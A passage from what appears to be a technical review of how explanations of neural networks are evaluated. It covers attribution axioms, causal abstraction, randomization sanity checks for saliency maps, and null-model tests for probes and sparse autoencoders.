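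A user with a precise question can often answer it by querying the model many times instead of relying on an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would reveal whether a 5% change to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, could change the output by more than 1%. This procedure would never give a false positive and would detect over 90% of such cases, provided the output does not change too steeply.

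Sundararajan and colleagues described completeness as a sanity check on whether a method's accounting was comprehensive. Bilodeau and colleagues give it as one of two reasons the scores mislead; the other is that the scores depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. A condition needed for dividing up an output can therefore make it harder to predict what a change would do.

### Definitions tied to a purpose

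Haufe and colleagues conclude from cases like these that researchers should define the problem before building a method. In their view, axioms such as sensitivity are meaningful sanity checks but do not define what makes an explanation correct or useful for a purpose.

Their simplest example involves a target Y, an unrelated quantity X₂, and a measurement X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model for predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ is X₁ + X₂, which gives each feature a weight of 1 and recovers Y exactly. If Y is 3 and X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −2 and the model outputs −2 + 5 = 3. If X₂ is 8 instead, X₁ is −5 and the output is still 3. X₂ carries no information about Y on its own, but the model must add it to cancel the −X₂ term in X₁.

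Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model correct another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted in an explanation of the model might wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease.

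The statistical association property was proposed to exclude this error. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input), integrated gradients and SHAP all lack it.

The statistical association property is only a necessary condition, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. A method that scored each feature by its correlation with the target would have the property without using the network at all, so its scores would stay the same whatever the weights were. The property also conflicts with the sensitivity axiom. For the model X₁ + X₂, the input (0, 1) and the baseline (0, 0) differ only in X₂ and produce different outputs, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for X₂. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so a suite that contained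 both conditions would reject every method.

Defenders of attribution can reply that it describes the model, not the world. The model X₁ + X₂ does use X₂, and an attribution that left this out would be wrong about the model. The two sides also consider different interventions. Editing X₂ in the model's input while leaving X₁ alone changes the output, but changing X₂ in the world also changes X₁, and the output stays the same.

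The reply is sound for a developer who wants to know which features they can drop from a model. It does not help a regulator who sees that a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute, because the model might be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another feature. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve the developer, the regulator, and a doctor worried about confounded data. They want researchers to find out what each user needs to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method. Sensitivity and the statistical association property then no longer conflict, because each is necessary for a different purpose.

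Defining a problem formally can also show that the available evidence is insufficient to solve it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues on recourse, the task of finding the smallest intervention that would change a model's decision. Because Karimi's group had defined the task, they could prove that it generally requires complete knowledge of how the variables cause one another, which observational data cannot supply. Failure tests might have exposed bad recommendations from one method after another without revealing that the data could not support good ones.

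### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed definition for explanations of mechanism. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set it out for causal models in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable.

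In one task, the input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and no for ACBB, where only the second pair does. If the algorithm runs on AABB but its result for the first pair is replaced with the one from ACBB, it should answer no.

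In the matching interchange intervention, the network runs on AABB, but the activations thought to hold the first result come from ACBB, so the output should change to "no". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Networks may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. The definition doesn't require the map to be linear, but researchers usually allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates.

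*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the restriction, the definition excludes almost nothing. The theorem covers any network that solves the task, keeps enough information at every layer to identify the input, and can produce every output from every layer. The inputs must also be countable, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Then every algorithm for the task has some alignment map that gives it a perfect score. Because the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate results from them, and after a swap it can select activations that produce the required output.

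Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem by testing networks that could not do the task. On a version of the four-symbol task, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were random. For language models, they used the same two-name task as Chen and colleagues, and an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models of several sizes, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size. Those models had learned nothing, so the fit must have come from the map.

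Not every search succeeded. For the four-symbol task, an algorithm that copied the first symbol before computing the answer stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to maps that were still not flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When the researchers trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low.

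That failure suggests restricting the definition to maps that work on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues also discuss allowing only linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, or weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, which seems to favour them. But they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned some of the task, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that linear maps are the right ones. Researchers who study probes had a similar argument about complexity and never settled it.

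*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared later, recommends more generally that researchers limit the class of admissible explanations, ask about a wider range of interventions, and compare each result with the same analysis of a randomised network. That comparison is a failure test, so the proposed fix for a definition that accepts too many explanations includes a failure test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations. This rules out explanations that get only the output right. But if the explanation has to predict the activations themselves, the network is its own best explanation. If it instead uses variables that people understand, someone has to translate between those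 variables and the activations, and allowing any translation brings back the problem that Sutter and colleagues found.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Scientists in other fields rarely have a definition of a correct theory, and choose between theories that fit the evidence by looking for qualities such as simplicity and scope. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose judging explanations of neural networks in the same way. One reason they give is that two research groups published incompatible explanations of how the same kind of network performs the same mathematical task, and both appeared valid.

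They hold that no complete list of sufficient criteria for an explanation is possible. Instead, they collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was devised, and being hard to vary, which means that no small modification improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. Another virtue is co-explanation, the ability to account for several observations together. Suppose two behaviours each appear in half of all cases, and both appear in the case at hand. An explanation that treats them as independent gives this combination a probability of ¼, while one that traces them to a single mechanism gives it ½. The second explains the combination better, although both explain each behaviour equally well on its own.

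The virtues can conflict, most obviously when a more accurate explanation is also more complicated. There is also no agreed measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. For SAEs, the usual measure is the number of directions active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead avoids splitting one feature into several and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

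Choosing the simplest explanation that has passed the tests is also risky when the tests have been weak. In the two-pathway network, this rule would have rejected the correct circuit after the output tests. To test whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more often true, researchers would need cases where they already know the mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs the most promising of the four approaches they assess. In this approach, researchers use an explanation of a network to help prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy. This turns two of the virtues into quantities that anyone can check, but nobody yet knows how to obtain informative proofs for much larger models.

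### Counterexamples to definitions

Definitions and lists of axioms, like methods, can fail when someone finds a case they handle badly. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy four of their axioms (completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance). They took this from a theorem about sharing costs, where greater demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that these conditions need not hold for neural networks, and that the claim, which implicitly concerned routes that never double back, is false.

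Consider the product x₁x₂, a smooth version of AND, and a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first loops through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The output rises by 1 each time x₂ increases while x₁ is 1, which happens twice, and falls by 1 when x₁ decreases while x₂ is 1. The scores are therefore −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to 1. A method that follows this route satisfies all four axioms, but the negative score for x₁ makes little sense because the output never falls when x₁ rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when the function never decreases.

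Sundararajan and Najmi had found a similar gap in the original argument for SHAP, which treated the symmetry axiom as redundant. They considered the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with features that are otherwise almost always 0. A method that always adds the features in the same order gives all the credit to the last one. This method satisfies the remaining axioms but differs from the Shapley value, which gives each feature a third of the credit. Lundstrom and colleagues found that their objection also undermined a later claim by Sundararajan and Najmi about the uniqueness of integrated gradients.

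Errors of this kind are mathematical, and a proof settles them. Other counterexamples depend on a judgement about the case. Sutter and colleagues' experiments count against unrestricted causal abstraction only because people already agree that a random network has not learned an algorithm for completing sentences with names. People can be confident of that without a general definition. They do not agree about suppressor variables, so Haufe and colleagues see a refutation in the same example that someone who wants a description of the model sees as a correct result.

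A formal definition therefore still has to be checked against cases, and no proof can show that it captures what people wanted. Haufe and colleagues accept that this applies to their own programme. Because nobody can formally validate a formalisation, they recommend that experts from several disciplines and professions agree on it, alongside an assessment of what its users need.

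## Randomization tests on image classifiers

The best-known failure test for explanations also relies on people agreeing that a random network has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when the network loses what it learned.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

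One of their two tests randomizes the network's weights. The researcher makes a saliency map with the trained network, replaces the output layer's weights with random values, and makes the map again. They then randomize the next layer down, and so on until no trained layer remains, comparing each new map with the original. A variant randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also ran it on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

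In the other test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorize them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels. For example, if maps of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

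Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels by score; one kept the signs of the scores and the other ignored them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares patterns patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. When the researchers compared real saliency maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicated a resemblance.

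| Method | What it computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Activations of a late layer, weighted by their average gradient | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the image | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
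| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Contribution of each pixel | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation's clearest failure was on the test that randomizes the weights. In a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, its maps looked almost the same whether the weights were trained or random. Shuffling the labels did change its maps, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

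The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. When the attributions kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation stayed high for absolute values, and people could still make out the shape of a bird in the map after several stages of randomization.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The maps closely resembled this output visually, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

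A very simple network suggests where the edges come from. It slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, the ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

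The paper concluded that every explanation method ignores some changes to the network or the data, and that a user should reject a method if it ignores something that matters for their task. Debugging a network requires maps that depend on its weights, for example, but studying only what its architecture contributes might not. Adebayo and colleagues hoped that their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Later accounts were often blunter. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed.

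### Signs and the outline of the image

The mixed verdict came out of a dispute. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had claimed more broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

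One choice was to ignore signs when comparing maps. Suppose three pixels have brightness 9, 5 and 1, and their gradients are 1, −1 and 1 in the trained network but −1, 1 and 1 in the random one. Gradient times input gives (9, −5, 1) and (−9, 5, 1), which rank the pixels in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is −1. Without the signs, both maps are (9, 5, 1) and the correlation is 1.

The other choice was to include black pixels. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals the baseline. The baseline was black, and so are nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high unsigned rank correlation regardless of what the networks compute. Sundararajan and Taly found that two random positive maps had a correlation above 0.8 when they shared zeros in half their pixels.

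The correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to zero when the maps kept their signs. When the comparison ignored signs and left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The remaining similarity came from the image, because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Multiplying the same images by pairs of random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424.

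Integrated gradients therefore passes the test if researchers keep the signs of its scores, so the result depends on how the scores are displayed as well as on the method. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim that passing made the method trustworthy, and they agreed that the way people view the maps needed more work. A user who sees an unsigned heat map may still be unable to tell a trained network from a random one.

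In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients for Inception with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half as high. They recommend that users compare both versions to see how much structure comes from the image.

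Without the multiplication, the scores also no longer measure contributions. A black pixel is unchanged from a black baseline, so it contributes nothing to the change in output in any network, trained or random. A correct map of contributions should therefore give black pixels a score of zero in both cases, and a test that penalizes those zeros risks rejecting a correct map.

### When the task decides the result

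Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make a sound method fail a randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps would then look alike even if the method had described both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs raise a similar problem because they often show one centred object.

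In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one would not:

- Researchers delete the bottom half of some MNIST digits, and the network has to detect the deletion.
- An image contains a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to identify the shape.
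- Two photographs appear side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a particular group of classes determines the label.

On these tasks, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test was no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and that the condition it checks may be too weak to distinguish between most methods.

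Their evidence consists mainly of example maps that they judged by eye. It shows that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, since a method that ignored them could not have picked out the espresso. It is less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph classifier, whose Guided Backpropagation maps may still look much the same after the network has lost everything it learned.

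The type of data matters too. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated their comparison on BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The integrated gradients scores changed almost completely after they randomized the top layer, with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. The positive and negative scores largely cancel, so the total retains little of the input's structure.

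The network's architecture can affect the result of a randomization test more than the choice of explanation method does. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied four methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They inspected maps for 15 detections and scored how strongly each method responded to random weights. All four methods got 7 points on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on another, SSD. Guided Backpropagation got only 1 on the third, Faster R-CNN.

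The score on EfficientDet-D0 was high because Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only in how it handles ReLUs. This detector has none, so the two methods are the same there. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and the maps lost a point under the scoring guide for such artifacts. The pattern also raised the SSIM, which the researchers measured separately, because the grids scored as similar even when they had shifted across the image.

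### Why noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the most detailed criticism. They started from the formula for SSIM. For a patch at the same position in two maps, A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean score in the patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps have the same mean, the first factor is 1 and the result depends on the covariance. The following values assume that both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01.

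| Maps before and after randomization | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partly similar | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Independent noise | 0 | 0.005 |

The test treats a low SSIM as good, so a program that ignores the network and draws fresh random numbers each time gets an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues proved that if the means and variances are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Normalizing the maps does not help, and Binder and colleagues also show that several other similarity measures have the same weakness.

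If a program generated its maps from random numbers, running it twice on the same network would reveal this, because the two maps would differ. A noisy gradient would pass this check because it is the same on every run. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so erratically from one input to the next that their statistics resemble noise. Binder and colleagues argue that this helps explain why gradient methods score so well on the randomization test, and that the test cannot separate the effect of random weights from the amount of noise in a method.

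### How much a correct map should change

Binder and colleagues show that randomizing only the upper layers need not change a correct map much, though the test also assumes that it will. Suppose the lower layers of a network compute h = x₁ + x₂, ignoring a third input, x₃, and the top layer outputs 3h. The gradient is (3, 3, 0). If randomization changes the top weight from 3 to −2, the gradient becomes (−2, −2, 0). Ignoring the signs and rescaling the largest score to 1 turns both maps into (1, 1, 0). A method could look more sensitive only by giving credit to x₃, which neither network uses, or by treating x₁ and x₂ differently, although both networks treat them alike.

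Real networks show the same effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above the twelfth layer of the image classifier VGG-16, explanations of a fish, a golf ball and a church kept much of their structure. They still marked uniform areas such as grass and water as unimportant, because the lower layers already responded weakly to those areas.

Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will also usually dominate the output even after the layers above it are randomized. If one activation is five times another and both receive random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker one makes the larger contribution only about 13% of the time.

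ResNets preserve still more because they have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them back in. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should change very little if the network still behaves almost as it did before.

These arguments do not fully defend Guided Backpropagation. Its maps also stayed nearly the same when every layer was random, so trained lower layers could not account for the similarity. The edge detector comparison suggests that the architecture might account for some of it, since even random filters respond differently to edges and uniform regions, but this is harder to establish for a large network than for one with a single filter.

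Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with occlusion, a type of altered-image experiment that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had distrusted. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions, one after another, with blurred patches. The prediction should fall quickly if a map gives the important regions the highest scores. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on occlusion than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all of which had beaten it on the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each part's contribution, showed the same reversal.

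The occlusion result is not decisive either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge the problem of implausible images, and add that altering the images differently would change the measurements. Blurring also removes sharp edges, so a map that marked edges might score well even if it depended little on the network's weights. Running an edge detector through the same occlusion test would help settle this. We cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the method, the randomization test or the occlusion test is at fault.

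Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the randomization test to rank explanation methods, but they accept its underlying idea that changing a network's weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect. The published version of their paper (2023) adds that researchers who tune a method on this test may select a noisier one.

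### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test to fix these faults. One reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 copies of the image, each with small random changes, before making the comparison. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers don't keep feeding the same information to the layers above.

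Removing noise from the maps first narrowed the differences between methods only slightly. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet. Gradient methods lost the most, which is consistent with Binder and colleagues' argument. Hedström and colleagues point out that noisiness is arguably part of a method, so removing it first could misrepresent the maps users will see.

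The other version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

To measure complexity, the researcher sorts the pixel scores into bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly. An edge detector scores zero because randomization does not change its map. Pure noise also scores close to zero, because it is as complex before randomization as after.

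Under this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing the 2018 result. Random maps generally ranked lower than under the original test, but not always last. In some settings, GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) or a version of LRP came slightly below them.

The new score makes its own assumption, that a correct explanation of a random network should be more complex than one of a trained network. It also ignores where a map's highlights are. If the highlights moved from the bird to the sky but the map's values kept the same distribution, the complexity would not change and the method would score zero.

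Hedström and colleagues checked whether each version's results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the new versions had the highest average reliability in all 16 combinations of task and methods, but many differences were small, and no average exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. No explanation method did best across all tasks.

### The test in recent use

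Researchers still use the test widely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. The outcome can depend heavily on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the most important 10% of patches in an image classifier's built-in explanation maps overlapped by only 0.109 before and after randomization, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The same maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest that they barely changed. The cosine stayed high because the maps were smooth and had no negative scores.

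Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar conflict when they randomized the last three layers of VGG-16. For their SplitLRP method, the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. They acknowledge Binder and colleagues' criticisms and call the test a complementary check. But they still interpret the low similarities of their other methods as evidence of exceptionally strong dependence on the weights, an inference those criticisms undermine.

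*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead compares the calculations that produce the maps. It describes an attribution as a distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and measures how far apart two networks' distributions are. When one image classifier was fully randomized, its paths before and after differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks, although the maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454. The calculation had depended on the weights, but the method lost much of that information when it condensed the calculation into one score per pixel. The paper concludes that the map still fails, which is what matters to a user who sees only the map.

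### Rejecting without ranking

There is still good reason to reject a method that gives the same map whatever the network's weights are, because nobody can use that map to find out what the network learned. This argument assumes only that the explanation is supposed to be about the trained network. It does not require a measure of similarity or a full definition of a correct explanation.

Few methods are insensitive in that strict sense. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, passes a yes-or-no test because its maps changed to some degree. Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that Guided Backpropagation fails because its maps changed so little. Both observations can be accurate, because even a yes-or-no test needs a threshold for how much change counts. An edge detector fails at any threshold, but for Guided Backpropagation the evidence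 supports a narrower warning that its maps can be almost useless for detecting what an ordinary photograph classifier has learned.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, asks researchers to report at least one of these tests and advises against using a method that is largely insensitive to randomization by itself to support strong claims about a network's reasoning. Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, since noise can pass, and Gupta and Arora have designed a method specifically to pass.

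Researchers cannot rank the remaining methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomized. A larger change might mean that a method tracks the weights more closely, that it is noisier, or that the similarity measure happens to favour it. To know whether a map changed by the right amount, researchers would need the correct explanations of both the trained and the randomized network, but the test was meant to work without them.

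## Randomization tests on language models

Researchers have also applied randomization tests to probes, SAEs and circuits in language models. They usually run a method on a network that has learned nothing and check whether the method still finds something, as Sutter and colleagues did for causal abstraction. Some call such findings dead salmons, after a brain imaging experiment.

### The dead salmon

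Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They presented the results at a conference in 2009 and later published them as *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*.

A brain scan is divided into small blocks called voxels, and a standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between looking at photographs and resting. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes one time in a thousand. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. Researchers often guard against this by ignoring very small clusters. The salmon's brain cavity nevertheless contained an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres, and its spinal column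 contained a smaller one.

The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Such a correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The simplest one divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of even one false positive among 130,000 voxels at 5% would require p < 0.0000004 for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues tried two less severe corrections. Neither left any active voxels, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Every major software package included such corrections, but about a quarter of the 260 relevant studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had not used one.

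*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the name to any case in which a full analysis still returns an explanation when the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example closely follows the original. The researchers fed 300 film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and tested many summaries of its activations for correlation with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but they were weak and the researchers did not expect them to survive a correction.

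A correction does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than the same analysis gives on a random network. The relevant comparison is then with the random network rather than with chance.

### Testing against null models

A null model is a comparison network known to lack the mechanism that researchers are looking for. To run the test, they choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and compute it for the trained network and for B null models. The p-value is

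p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy and scores lower on each of 20 random networks. Then p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If one random network also reaches 80%, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

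The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained network as one of the 21. If the trained network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 21.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each. The first kind predicted sentiment from BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 film reviews. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on re-initialized networks. Their advantage over the probes on re-initialized networks did tend to grow in later layers.

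A random version of BERT can do well on this task because it still gives each word its own vector, known as an embedding. The average over a review then works like a scrambled list of its words, and a probe can learn that the vector for "superb" tends to appear in positive reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but this probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it did.

The second kind of probe predicted each word's part of speech. These probes beat the null models only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers still contain the information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

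The third experiment revisited a finding that language models represent where places are in the world. Probes read the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160m. This time, the null models kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomized. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end of the network. Pythia's layers do add something to its representation of geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

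### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers can check a probe's predictions against correct labels, but they don't know which directions an SAE should find, so they often use automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages where a direction is active and writes a description, such as "words of praise". The score measures how well the model can then use that description to predict where the direction is active in other passages.

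Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of those models. One version had all its weights randomized, another kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other weights, and a third was the model before training. They also used a control with trained weights in which each token received a new random vector as its embedding every time it appeared.

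In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized scores was wider in the smallest models. A high score evidently required a consistent vector for each token, but not trained weights.

Heap and colleagues show with a small calculation how a random network can preserve structure that an SAE will find. Suppose an activation is 2a + 3b, where a and b are directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 2Wa + 3Wb. The result is still a sum of two directions in the same amounts, so an SAE that could find a and b in the input could find Wa and Wb in the output. In other experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

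The directions that SAEs found in random networks tended to be active on one token or a few. In trained networks, directions responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as they would if they represented more abstract ideas. The automated score did not reflect this difference, because "active on the word 'Tuesday'" can be an excellent description of a direction that is active only on that word. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They also suggest that an SAE on a random network may faithfully describe the simple computation that the network performs.

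The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a task on which random networks do much worse. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks given transcripts of chess games, and tested how well the SAEs' directions could reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on a trained network and 0.01 on a random one. A chess position depends on all the moves so far, so a network that only passes on the current token does not contain the position. So whether a score separates trained from random networks depends partly on how much of the answer is already in the input.

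### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each direction is, and a decoder, which holds the directions and adds them up to rebuild the activations. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

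- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random, so training adjusts little more than the activation thresholds and the directions.

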